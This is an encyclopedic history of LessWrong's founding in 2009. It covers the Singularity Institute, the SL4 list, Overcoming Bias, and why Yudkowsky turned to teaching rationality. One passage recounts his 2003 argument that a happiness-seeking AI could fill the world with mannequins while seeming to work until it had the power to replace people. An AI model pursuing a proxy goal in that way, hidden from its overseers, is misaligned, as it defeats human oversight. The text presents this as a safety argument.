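# The founding of LessWrong in 2009 as a rationality project of the Singularity Institute

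## What were the Singularity Institute and Overcoming Bias before 2009?

LessWrong is a community website about how to reason well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), opened it in February and March 2009. Its first contents were essays he had already published on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgement. He was then a salaried researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with machines more intelligent than people. The institute came to regard the site as an important source of recruits, but in the first months Yudkowsky asked users not to discuss the institute's subject. Both the interest in recruits and the restriction on discussion developed from events of the previous nine years.

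### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky was twenty when he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000.

The institute used the word "Singularity" in a fairly narrow sense. In *The SIAI Voice*, a bulletin he sent to supporters as executive director, Emerson (2004) defined it as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Very rapid change was supposed to follow, since a mind smarter than its makers could presumably design one smarter still. Emerson listed several possible routes, including brain–computer interfaces, genetic engineering and the computer emulation of a scanned brain. The institute focused on AI because it expected AI to arrive before brain–computer interfaces,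 and because it thought a small organisation could do more to advance AI. By AI it meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do, as opposed to "narrow" AI such as a program that only plays chess.

The Singularity Institute, which has called itself MIRI since 2013, says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. This goal rested on Yudkowsky's belief in "supermorality", the idea that a mind far more intelligent than ours would, for that reason, also be far morally better. He had held this belief since about 1996, according to *The final book of rationality* (2018). If it is true, there is little reason to go slowly and no separate problem of safety to solve.

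He gave up the belief within about three years, though his views did not change all at once. In its early tax filings, the institute already stated that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, set out the design features that he thought a benevolent AI would need. Safety was therefore on the agenda by 2001, but by his own later account, he still had no real sense that the project could fail.

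In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated his change of mind to late 2002, when he concluded that his 1997 AI proposals would have been fatal if anyone had carried them out. Until then he had argued that some risk of a fundamental mistake was tolerable. He had also said, as other AGI researchers did, that a project that stopped to work on safety would lose to projects that did not care. He now saw both arguments as evasions, since being the best available project is no protection if that project also fails. He decided that the only rule that would have saved him in his earlier ignorance was to refuse to proceed until he positively knew it was safe.

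That is a recollection, written six years later by the man whose mind had changed, but the institute's documents from the time broadly fit it. Emerson reported that by May 2004 the institute's policy was to start no project that carried a major existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) until someone had proved that the net result would be good for everyone. But the older ambition remained. In the same bulletin, Emerson wrote of accelerating the Singularity as well as protecting it, announced that the design for the world's first AGI was nearly complete, and advertised for programmers to build it.

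Commenters on the 2008 essay disagreed about the new rule. One argued that anyone who tried to solve the safety problem without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and would still be working on it when somebody else built the first powerful AGI. Another answered that there was no point in finishing sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome, although work on AGI designs might still teach a safety researcher something. The institute never settled the disagreement either. In 2007 its stated mission became to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and to create a research community around it. A year later it gave a grant towards OpenCog, a project to write AGI software under Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research.

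Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI", with a capital F, to describe what he now wanted, an AI that was more capable than people and whose goals reliably preserved what people value. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that the word refers to a mind's ultimate values and how it finally behaves, in an exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He argued that a single mind more powerful than every rival could be perfectly Friendly if it did not kill people or order them around.

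Very few people did all this, with very little money. In spring 2004 the institute was looking for major donors to match gifts of up to $10,000, and the whole sum was to go towards what Emerson called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. Emerson thanked donors for four gifts that March and April, one of $7,000, one of $1,200 and two of $200. Five other donors gave a total of $280 a month. The team that was to build the AI had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky.

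The institute's situation improved after it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of donations in a fundraiser the following winter and then joined the board of advisers. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University, and the conference became annual the next year. By 2008 the institute also ran a series of interviews and a summer intern programme, and Google's Summer of Code paid for eleven interns to work on OpenCog. Even so, Timelines records only four staff appointments up to the end of 2008: Christian Rovner as volunteer coordinator, Emerson as executive director, Michael Anissimov as advocacy director and Goertzel as director of research.

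Yudkowsky was a Research Fellow at the Singularity Institute. He was using that title by November 2002, when he signed it to an email headed *The nature of academia* (2002), in a discussion about finding new support for the fellowship. Donors were paying him to develop the theory of Friendly AI, so some of them later became uneasy about how much time he spent blogging. One supporter, commenting on the essay *rationality common interest of many causes*, admitted to having worried that he was writing posts instead of working on the theory.

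### The SL4 mailing list

Before he had a blog, Yudkowsky ran a mailing list called SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". *History of Less Wrong*, by Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues, places its creation around 2001, but the first message dates from 6 February 2000, some months before the institute existed. According to one early member's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, Yudkowsky had argued on an older list for extropians, a group of technological optimists, that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know. SL4 was for people who wanted to discuss the most shocking level. They talked about superintelligent AI and threats to human survival, among other things. One of the main questions was whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default, and Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous.

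In an exchange from May 2003, Yudkowsky criticised a proposal to give an AI the goal of human happiness, which it would recognise from faces, voices and body language after training by experts on human behaviour. He argued that an AI could satisfy this goal by filling the world with tiny mechanical mannequins. He added that the design would appear to work for as long as the AI lacked the power to replace people, so nobody would notice the flaw in time. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, disagreed, arguing that the essence of intelligence is a model of the world that predicts long-term effects.

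Yudkowsky had an ordinary disagreement with Hibbard, a computer scientist with a considered position, but his complaint about the list was that many members could not reason. According to Deku-shrub and colleagues, he often expressed annoyance and disappointment that the people he argued with did not think in ways he considered obviously rational, and he tried without success to teach them Bayes' theorem.

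The theorem is a rule for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose that one person in a hundred has a disease, and that a test detects 80% of the sick but also gives a false alarm for 10% of the healthy. By Bayes' theorem, someone who tests positive has only about a 7.5% chance of being ill, because the healthy are so numerous that false alarms far outnumber true positives. Many people guess that the person is probably ill. The memoirist recalls failing at basic reasoning of this type, and says that Yudkowsky grew so frustrated in one exchange that he wrote a guide to the theorem. His *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning* appeared in 2003.

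It is hard to judge from these two accounts how bad the reasoning on SL4 was, because both come from people who later joined LessWrong and who tell the story as its prehistory. The memoir is at least a confession rather than an accusation. Its author thought that the members were intelligent enough and that many already believed AGI would be dangerous, but that they were still no use to the project because they did not know how to think well. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the list that he hoped to write a book on rationality, which might attract the very bright programmers the institute needed. The list was losing its energy by then, and he also gradually withdrew from its chat channel.

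### Overcoming Bias and the Sequences

He found his next audience on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, started in November 2006. The first post seems to date from the 20th. Hanson wrote in a short autobiography that tenure, which he had won in 2005, allowed him to start the blog. At about the same time, he became a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

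Overcoming Bias's connection to the Oxford institute seems to have consisted mainly of the institute's name on the page and of people, including Hanson and Bostrom, who belonged to both. The blog's *About* page says that the organisations it listed as supporters never paid anyone to write and did not necessarily endorse the views there. Authors kept the copyright in their own posts. The tie looked closer to outsiders. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a news item from the launch week, presented the blog as part of the institute, and nameandnature (2008), a reader who recommended it to friends two years later, called it the institute's blog.

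Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces an early snapshot of the blog that lists 21 contributors. Some were academics with no particular stake in AI, such as the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz and the philosopher Michael Huemer. Others, like the programmer Hal Finney, came from the circle around the extropians and SL4. The blog eventually had a few dozen authors, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts.

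"Bias" here means a systematic mistake that human minds tend to make. In his opening statement, Hanson named overconfidence and wishful thinking, and added that people readily convince themselves they have corrected for such faults when they have not. He proposed that contributors spend a little less effort on each particular topic and a little more on the general problem of being less biased. The remedies he had in mind included statistical tools, aids to gathering data, and social institutions that discourage bias. AI was at most a side interest. The blog's list of common topics, preserved on the LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* page, runs from cognitive psychology through microeconomics to decision theory, and ends with "even a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then".

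Yudkowsky emphasized the individual reasoner. *Overcoming Bias Summaries* (Zahra, 2009) condenses each of his essays to a sentence and summarizes the first, *The Martial Art of Rationality*, as the claim that rationality is a technique to be trained. Yudkowsky and his readers used "rationality" to mean both forming accurate beliefs (epistemic rationality) and choosing actions that achieve one's goals (instrumental rationality). Those goals could be of any kind, and the word did not mean coldness or a preference for logic over feeling.

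Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias grew into what readers call the Sequences. The EA Forum's *LessWrong* page describes these as thematic collections of posts meant to be read in a set order, and they later became a book. MIRI lists their subjects as human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. He finished them in April 2009, after the move to LessWrong, so he wrote nearly all of them on Overcoming Bias. He posted there almost daily, including 25 posts on a single dispute in about four weeks from mid-November 2008. By that autumn he was writing about AI regularly. Four essays published between 28 September and 5 October 2008 used the faults of AGI researchers and his own past errors as lessons in how to think: *Above-Average AI Scientists*, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, *Beyond the Reach of God* and *My Bayesian Enlightenment*.

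In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would outrun the rest of the world, an event they nicknamed "foom". Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world. He then pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team pioneered the computer mouse on a similar plan but came nowhere near dominating anything. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky answered that an AI, unlike Engelbart's team, would be improving the thing that made the improvements, and neither man conceded. The book of the debate collects 55 posts up to 15 December, 27 by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky and three by guests, so a blog about human bias averaged more than one post a day about AI for about five weeks. When Yudkowsky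 opened LessWrong ten weeks later, he asked its users to avoid the subject for a while.

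## Why did an institute concerned with AI set out to teach rationality?

Yudkowsky began teaching rationality because he had asked people to work on AI, or to pay for the work, and too few had agreed. He gave this reason in *Rationality*, an essay subtitled "Common Interest of Many Causes". According to a repost, MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Rationality*, the essay first appeared on 29 March 2009, in LessWrong's opening weeks. Yudkowsky wrote that many causes gain when people reason better, and that his own was an extreme case. "After years of bogging down", he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". "Recursed" is a programming term, and here it means that he had left the main job, Friendly AI, to produce people who could help with it.

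In March 2009 the subject of the sentence was "The Institute Which May Not Be Named", a joke about the site's temporary request to avoid the Singularity and AGI as topics. The later book edition replaces this with the organisation's new name, "The Machine Intelligence Research Institute".

Yudkowsky said more about this difficulty in 2011, when the mathematician John Baez interviewed him. Baez had thought of him as an AI researcher but now had the impression that he was trying to start a community of people who wanted to become more rational. Yudkowsky replied that his long-term goals had not changed. After a few years of "beating my head against the wall" trying to get others involved, he had realised that he had to go back and explain the basics before people could follow the advanced arguments. He said that saving the world through AI research could not compete with a "Society for Treating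 Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" unless the audience knew about scope insensitivity, the affect heuristic and marginal expected utility.

People show scope insensitivity when their concern doesn't grow with the number of victims. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging facts about a thing by how one feels about it. In one experiment that Yudkowsky liked to cite, people who heard about the benefits of a food preservative then rated it as less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks. Marginal expected utility is the good that one more dollar or hour can be expected to do, allowing for the chance that it does nothing.

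*Something to Protect* (Yudkowsky, 2008) started a long argument among its readers over a choice between two options. One saves 400 lives for certain. The other has a 90% chance of saving 500 lives and a 10% chance of saving nobody, so it saves 0.9 × 500 = 450 on average. One reader said he would take the certain 400 if the choice came once, and the gamble if it came repeatedly. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had already taken a similar gamble with his career. He could have become a firefighter or an emergency medical technician and almost certainly prevented several deaths in the next year, but he had chosen to work on a danger that was very unlikely to arrive in that year. A donor who insists on the certain 400 will probably also prefer funding an ambulance service to funding the Singularity Institute.

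The same readers also found a problem with this way of thinking, known as Pascal's Mugging. If a large enough stake can outweigh any improbability, a stranger can get money from you by threatening a large enough harm. One reader illustrated this with a mock message in which the "Dark Lords of the Matrix" demanded $100 for the institute. The readers did not agree on a solution, so people could know the basics and still disagree about how far to trust them in a case like the institute's.

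The argument about AI also required careful reasoning. Yudkowsky gave Baez a short version. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so it should be physically possible to build a mind that runs a million times faster than ours and does a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Such a mind would try to keep whatever goals it started with, just as Gandhi, who does not want people to die, would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not yet prove this formally. There are also so many possible kinds of mind that it is a mistake to ask what "AIs" will do, as if they were a foreign tribe with a single set of customs. If all this is right, the builders have to get the goals right at the start. A listener who makes a mistake at any of these steps ends up thinking either that there is no danger or that a clever machine will naturally be kind, which Yudkowsky himself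 had believed in the 1990s.

### A shared supply of careful people

In the March 2009 essay, Yudkowsky thought that supporters of atheism and of legal marijuana faced a milder form of his problem, since even a sympathetic bystander needs slightly more rationality than usual to see their case. People would have to be more honest with themselves about their motives and give more weight to unwelcome facts. He therefore thought every such group would benefit if somebody else taught its potential supporters to reason.

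Yudkowsky proposed that the groups share the work of teaching rationality. They could point their supporters to common teaching material and spread "a little rationality on the side". Some people taught by an atheist group would go on to campaign for drug reform, and vice versa. He expected many of his own pupils to take no interest in his project, and he said this was fine: "You can't capture all the value you create". He thought that trying to capture it all could have bad side effects.

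The arrangement works only if the groups stop treating one another as rivals for a fixed number of rational people. Each group must be able to keep quiet about its own cause while teaching, even if it is sure that no other cause matters as much. Yudkowsky wanted arguments over priorities kept to specialised venues, away from the main discussion.

One early reader gave a reason why no charity would do this teaching on its own. Many charities would gain if donors took numbers more seriously, but a charity that said so would seem to be discussing people's lives in the cold language of cost-effectiveness, and would put off the donors who most needed to hear it. An organization that wasn't asking for donations would risk less by saying it.

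Yudkowsky also considered the objection that causes do compete, because a dollar given to one is not available for another. He answered that people do not manage their money or willpower so consistently. They keep separate mental accounts for different kinds of spending, and they spread their gifts around to feel less regret if one project fails. Hearing about another cause may therefore increase the total they give. He called most potential supporters "altruistic akrasics", people who wish they could make themselves do more good. If they hear a fight over which cause is best, they may give less to all of them.

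Yudkowsky supported this with a remark by the incoming president of an organisation, who said it had little luck telling people "This is the best thing you can do", whereas the X-Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for technical feats, had great success telling rich people "Here is a cool thing you can do". Yudkowsky concluded that "best" adds little motivation and a much heavier burden of proof. This is plausible, but it rests on one person's observation about two organisations that differed in many other ways.

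Yudkowsky's tolerance of other causes had limits. In the original essay he said that someone with a project to find warm homes for stray puppies was probably exploiting bugs in human psychology for personal gain. Several readers were annoyed, and one replied that moral progress consists in widening the circle of compassion. The book edition replaces the puppies with salsa lessons, which people are unlikely to defend as a contribution to human progress. Yudkowsky also foresaw that a group might take recruits from the shared pool without ever telling its own members about the other causes, and he suggested that the shared material could then stop mentioning that group. This would let whoever ran the shared material, which in 2009 was largely Yudkowsky, decide who counted as a fellow cause.

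A commenter on MinibearRex's repost rejected the whole bargain. He argued that anyone who believes a project is the best one should promote it, and that a rule against comparing projects mostly helps the projects that break it. The backer of a bad project would also ask for such a rule. Yudkowsky had partly answered this objection by leaving a place for comparisons, though that helps only if people use it.

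The bargain also favoured the institute more than it appeared to. Yudkowsky asked the causes not to rank themselves in public, but he told Baez that the audience needed to learn marginal expected utility, which is a tool for ranking causes. A charity that attracts donors with cute animals has good reason to avoid a school that teaches them to compare causes. Yudkowsky believed his own cause would rank first, so the institute could accept losing some students to others.

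### The appeal that went wrong

Nine days earlier, in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, Yudkowsky had described one of his attempts to raise money in the ordinary way, an annual appeal that he ran in the early years of "a nonprofit organization that may not be named". The book version identifies the organization as the institute.

The organisation needed money and was growing too slowly, so he put "some force and poetry" into the appeal and sent it to several mailing lists that covered most of its likely supporters, who were mainly atheists, libertarians, programmers and science fiction fans. Almost at once, people began to post their reasons for not giving. Some questioned the institute's philosophy. Others suggested other sources of money but did not offer to approach anybody themselves.

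Donations were arriving through PayPal at the same time. One person sent $111.11 with a note about having decided to give a little more, and others wrote privately that the appeal had finally prompted them to donate. None of them said so on the lists, so each donor saw no sign of any others. The next day's messages contained no thanks, only arguments that the gift had been a mistake. Yudkowsky contrasted this with his childhood synagogue, where members called out their pledges from their seats and raised any objections at another time.

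Yudkowsky blamed rationalists' poor coordination partly on embarrassment about strong feelings and partly on a "culture of objections", in which people show their intelligence by finding faults and feel foolish when they simply agree. An acquaintance with a rationalist cause used to ask why the Raelians, a flying-saucer religion, could interest tens of thousands of people in nonsense when his own cause could not get a thousand to work on it. Yudkowsky warned his readers against imitating the Raelians, since there may be a hundred failed saucer cults for every famous one, but he thought rationalists should ask why they coordinated worse than a saucer cult.

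The story complicates the plan to create rationalists. The people on those lists were already unusually fond of argument, and more skill at it might have made the next appeal go worse. Yudkowsky recognized this risk and cited an experiment in which politically opinionated students who knew more about the issues were less moved by evidence against their views, because they had more material for arguing against it. He wrote that teaching only the techniques of individual reasoning would be a good way to make sure that a group never accomplished anything together, so he wanted lessons to cover agreeing as well as disagreeing.

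He wrote as a disappointed fundraiser, and he did not say how much the appeal raised or whether it did worse than in other years. He also set aside the possibility that the critics of the institute's philosophy were right, in which case their messages helped other readers. But his main complaint would hold even then, because he asked only that supporters speak as freely as critics.

### Researchers and supporters

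Accounts of the plan conflate two aims that would call for rather different websites. One was to train people to do research on Friendly AI. The other was to increase the number of people who could follow the case for that research and fund it.

Deku-shrub and colleagues describe only the research aim. They say Yudkowsky mostly stopped posting on SL4 to work on AI safety himself, but made less progress than he wanted. He then turned to teaching the skills that such research requires, and planned to continue until there was a culture that would let him return to his own work while still finding and training new researchers. He had this aim well before he had a blog, since in a message of April 2003 he hoped that a book on rationality would attract brilliant programmers. The essay on the common interest of many causes, however, is mostly about supporters and sympathetic bystanders. In his answer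 to Baez he spoke of getting "other people involved", which could mean researchers or supporters.

If the aim was to find researchers, the site needed only a few people, but they had to be exceptional. Yudkowsky told Baez that a colleague who had trained for mathematics competitions once proved in thirty seconds a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour. Yudkowsky was then trying to work out how an AI could rewrite its own program and still trust the result. One obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. An AI that acted only on reasoning it had proved sound might therefore be unable to trust its own successor, or itself. Studying a list of cognitive biases would not teach someone to solve this problem.

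Yudkowsky thought his essays would help such a person. He told LessWrong's users that he had developed his techniques while working on his own problem, and that in 2000 he had been nowhere near capable of the job. He said anyone who attacked a similar problem would find many more of the essays useful, even necessary. He called what others were seeing the "backwash" of that work, and said he had not made it to improve everyday life. On this view, the ideal reader was a gifted young mathematician who habitually checked their own thinking. The site should be demanding, and it should not matter much if most visitors left. It should also discuss AI sooner or later, because researchers need practice on the actual problem.

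If the aim was to find supporters, the size of the readership mattered far more. A donor has to be able to follow the argument about AI but does not need to add to it, so the site should be easy to read and cover subjects that interest many kinds of people. It should reach people with money or influence, and it can leave AI out for some time without losing much. One early reader told Yudkowsky that the group he had assembled seemed youngish, and neither terribly wealthy nor well connected. This reader thought that donations from all of them might do some good, but that they could probably do far more in some less obvious way. A young readership with little money suits a search for researchers better than a search for donors, although this description of the readers was only one person's impression.

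The two aims also differ in how much they depend on the teaching being effective. An institute looking for supporters may not need its essays to improve anybody, as long as good reasoners come to read them. An institute training researchers does need them to improve, and improvement is difficult to measure. *The Craft and the Community*, which sums up the essays on rationalist groups that Yudkowsky wrote in March and April 2009, distinguishes three sorts of test. A "reputational" test shows that a teacher or a school succeeds at something real, such as running a hedge fund, without showing exactly why. An "experimental" test, such as a well-validated survey, can be run on each of a hundred students. An "organizational" test has to certify individuals even when they have strong incentives to cheat. Yudkowsky thought that the quality of these tests would determine how far the craft could advance.

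One of his readers said that nobody could create a rationalist, and that it was a delusion of grandeur to think otherwise. People do that work themselves, the reader said, "with a little help from your friends". Even if the reader was right, the site could have been a good way to find people who had already done the work.

### Keeping his own cause out of the lessons

Yudkowsky had begun leaving AI out of his lessons before LessWrong existed. In *Something to Protect*, published in January 2008, he explained why anyone becomes rational in the first place, without saying what he himself was protecting. He argued that a person must care about something more than they care about their current way of thinking. Someone who values only "being rational" may keep using an approved method after it has stopped working, whereas someone with lives at stake has a reason to drop it.

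One reader asked Yudkowsky where he had "skin in the game". He replied that naming his cause would have turned a piece on rationality into "overt propaganda", and that the reader could find the answer on his website. Another reader worried that the work would end up as a way to attract libertarians and people who hoped to live practically forever, and to dismiss everyone else as "sentimentally irrational".

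A year later, shortly before LessWrong opened, he answered the question in a follow-up essay on Overcoming Bias. He had left his cause out on purpose because the lesson did not belong to any one cause. He expected even aliens with quite different values to have the same Bayes' theorem, and he thought mentioning his own project would have harmed the integrity of the piece. He then said he was protecting a good future for humanity, rather than Friendly AI itself. He believed that human values so far existed only in human brains, and that something more powerful that did not share them would destroy nearly everything worth having. He thought a correctly designed AI was the safest way to prevent that. He closed by promising to go back to "plain old rationality" on Monday.

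He never hid the cause, but he kept the lessons separate from the appeal for money. An atheist group was unlikely to send its members to lessons that ended by asking them to fund AI research. The separation also made the lessons easier to trust, because a student who knows which conclusion the teacher wants has reason to wonder whether the teacher chose the exercises to lead there.

But the separation could not entirely remove that suspicion, as the reader who sensed a recruiting mechanism had already shown. The essay may even have strengthened the mechanism. One reader wrote that nothing was desperately important to him and that, according to Yudkowsky, he could not just pick something. He asked whether he was doomed. Yudkowsky said he could not answer from experience, because he had not had to search for his own cause. A reader who accepted the essay and had no cause would presumably start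 looking for one, and Yudkowsky presented his own on his website.

### Was a second path necessary?

In *The Singularity Wars*, JoshuaFox (2013), a supporter of the institute, granted that the turn to rationality had been a highly successful tactic for bringing in researchers and organisers. But he called it a distraction as a strategy for protecting humanity from AI.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, replied in the comments that the focus on rationality had been "quite purposeful" and quoted Yudkowsky's line about years of bogging down. He said the institute's writing about advanced technology "wasn't locating/creating enough people" who could think sensibly about the future, so Yudkowsky built a community around good thinking. Once the community included many people who could see why human values are complex and easy to lose, the institute "started pushing on AI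 again".

Muehlhauser was in a good position to know the institute's view, but he had not witnessed the decision. He said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he had been an intern and then a researcher at the institute before he became director, and he told Fox that he had no first-hand knowledge of the board's affairs between 2007 and 2010. His standard of success is also slightly circular. He described the community as ready once its members accepted one of the institute's main premises, so a careful person who examined the premise and rejected it would not have counted.

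Fox said his doubts came from his own experience. He had found the institute's website by chance in 2005, and its writing about AI had been enough for him. He had assumed that others would do the same, which he now called "one of those biases", and he conceded that the rationality work had been much better at bringing in good people. Muehlhauser agreed that the writings on AI had brought in many useful people, including Fox, Edwin Evans and Louie Helm, "but not enough of them", though neither man gave any numbers.

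An invented example shows what would have to be true for the indirect path to win. Suppose that in one year the institute can put its case about AI directly to 10,000 people, and that one in a thousand joins. That makes 10 recruits. Or it can spend the year publishing essays on reasoning, which attract 50,000 readers because they are useful to people with no interest in AI. Of these, 4% study the essays seriously, half of the serious students later hear the case about AI, and 3% of those who hear it join:

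$$50{,}000 \times 0.04 \times 0.5 \times 0.03 = 30$$

In this example the indirect path yields three times as many recruits, although 1,970 of the 2,000 serious students (98.5%) never join. Yudkowsky said he was content not to capture the value of those who don't join.

The result depends heavily on study making people more receptive. In this example, 3% of students join, compared with 0.1% of strangers. If only 1% of students joined, both approaches would recruit the same number of people, so study has to make a person at least ten times as likely to join. The share of students who ever hear about AI matters just as much. Teachers who keep quiet about their cause may attract more students, but they have to tell them about it at some point. If only a tenth of the serious students learn about the institute's work, 200 people hear the case and six join, which is fewer than would join if asked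 directly.

The example also assumes that the institute would otherwise have missed all thirty recruits. Some, like Fox, would have found its website anyway, and each of them reduces the advantage. A project that needs mathematicians would also need a different count, since thirty new donors may include no one who can work on Löb's theorem.

Muehlhauser added that the people who had arrived through the writing on AI were probably better thinkers after they read the Sequences. That would be a reason to write the essays even if they recruited nobody. Fox still thought that an institute for AI research should not also teach rationality, and he was pleased that the institute had moved the teaching into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, in late 2012.

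## How and why did LessWrong separate from Overcoming Bias?

Yudkowsky publicly raised the future of Overcoming Bias on 17 November 2008, five days into his debate with Hanson about AI. In *Whither OB?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he told readers that Hanson planned to post less after the debate, and that he himself was well behind schedule on other work and would stop posting daily. The two of them wrote most of the blog, so it could not continue as it was.

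Yudkowsky saw three options for the blog. The first was to find seven good authors who would each write one post a week. The second was to let readers write posts and vote on them, with editors moving the best to a front page. The third was to close the blog to new posts and leave the archive online. A colleague he called Nick, presumably Bostrom, had said the blog should not keep going if that meant a slow decline.

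Overcoming Bias was then getting more than 250,000 page views a month, and Yudkowsky did not want to waste that audience. He also had some evidence that readers could write good posts. The blog's most popular post ever was *My Favorite Liar*, in which an occasional contributor, Kai Chang, described a professor who put one false statement into every lecture. If a tenth of the readers each had one story that good, the blog would have plenty to publish, but neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had time to vet them all. Yudkowsky thought readers could do much of the sorting by voting. Although it felt premature, he wanted to try to launch "an online rationalist community".

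At this stage, he recommended keeping Overcoming Bias going with fewer but equally serious posts, and opening a second, less serious site where users could contribute shorter and more frequent ones. He had plenty of "light stuff" of his own to put there.

Many of the readers who replied said they would be happy with fewer posts, and several admitted that they could not keep up. They were more doubtful about the community site. One described the blog as the "Robin and Eliezer show" with occasional guests, and others expected a site run by votes to end up like Digg and Reddit, where users voted on links and, in these readers' opinion, the discussion was poor. Another reader suggested putting the best community post of the week on the Overcoming Bias home page, but somebody else warned that a two-tier system would turn into a competition for status. Someone also advised that the blog and the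 community site should serve different purposes, which is roughly what happened.

### The front-page plan

The domain lesswrong.com was registered on 10 December 2008, five days before the debate about AI ended, according to the record that Timelines cites. Yudkowsky described a definite plan in a post called "OB Status Update", which GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong's archive, dates to 27 January 2009.

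The plan was for a more open sister site, provisionally named "Less Wrong". It would use Reddit's source code but let users write full posts as well as share links. Every post would appear on LessWrong, where readers would vote it up or down. The chief editors would then promote the posts they approved of to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as LessWrong's front page.

Yudkowsky believed that Google penalised duplicate content, so a promoted post would move from LessWrong to Overcoming Bias with all its comments and tags. Readers who wanted only the best material could stay on Overcoming Bias, and anyone who wanted to read everything, or to write, would go to LessWrong. An unknown author could reach the blog's whole audience with one good post. This plan was closer to a single site with two levels than to Yudkowsky's November proposal of two sites for two kinds of writing.

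He estimated that one to two weeks of work remained, and he had saved a last series of essays, on building rationalist communities, for the new site. Once it was running, he meant to organise more of his old posts into sequences, "and perhaps some of Robin's", which suggests that he still thought of the two men's writing as one collection.

Yudkowsky was already using the blog's audience to find people for the Singularity Institute, which he called his host organisation. He ended the announcement with the news that Emerson was leaving as the institute's executive director and Michael Vassar was arriving as president. Vassar would be in the San Francisco Bay Area for only a couple of days, so Yudkowsky suggested that anyone there who was seriously interested in getting involved should talk to one of them.

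Yudkowsky told readers that the editors might split off Overcoming Bias again if the readership did not supply good posts. One commenter thought this quite likely, because he said hardly anyone besides Hanson and Yudkowsky was submitting main posts and he did not see why a new format would change that. He liked to comment, but writing good posts regularly would take so much time that he would rather start his own blog. Yudkowsky reassured sceptics that the editors did not have to promote anything they disliked.

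Hanson qualified the plan in the comments. He said that Yudkowsky was developing a new website and would tentatively use his position as an editor of Overcoming Bias to promote some posts from it, for a period that would depend on their quality and relevance. Yudkowsky expected Overcoming Bias to become the new site's front page, whereas Hanson expected it to remain a separate blog that would accept some posts from Yudkowsky's site on trial. Hanson's condition of relevance also meant that he might reject a well-written post if it was off-topic for the blog.

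### The plan changes

GreaterWrong dates the new site's introductory page, *About Less Wrong*, to 23 February. The surviving text, which editors may have changed later, still describes LessWrong as a sister site to Overcoming Bias. On the evening of 26 February in the United States, Yudkowsky announced a test version in *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story at Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009). Readers could register and comment, but only administrators could post. He directed readers to a thread where they could describe how they had become rationalists, a question he had recently asked to break an awkward silence at an Overcoming Bias meetup.

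In the same announcement, he said that he, Hanson and Nick had revised some of their plans for how the two sites would fit together after further discussion, but he did not say what they had changed. For the moment, they would just see whether the site was stable and how voting and threaded replies affected the tone of the comments.

The separation was clear by 5 March, when Yudkowsky opened posting to anyone whose comments had earned at least 20 upvotes. In *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009), he wrote that each site would show the other's five most recent posts in its sidebar, and that Overcoming Bias readers should not expect more regular summaries of LessWrong posts. He did not mention a shared front page. One reader asked how he and Hanson would decide which site a post belonged on. Another was not sure why they needed two sites, since everything could go on LessWrong.

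The editors had said they might separate the sites if readers failed to write good posts. That cannot be why they dropped the plan, because they revised it before readers could post. Readers began posting soon after they were able to. GreaterWrong lists posts from 13 and 14 March by the users thomblake, MBlume and PhilGoetz, and by Scott Alexander, who later became well known for his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander's *The Least Convenient Possible World* has a score of 304, against 107 for an essay that Yudkowsky posted a few hours earlier. These scores include votes from later years, so they are a poor guide to what the editors thought in March 2009, but readers were clearly writing posts that other readers valued.

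### Why sources disagree on the founding date

LessWrong opened in stages, and writers date its beginning to different ones. An old version of LessWrong's About page gives February 2009, which fits the test version. The EA Forum gives early March, which fits when readers were first allowed to post. In Slate Star Codex's *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014), Alexander first remembered the date as 11 March, then decided that it was "more like March 5", so he celebrated the fifth birthday a week late.

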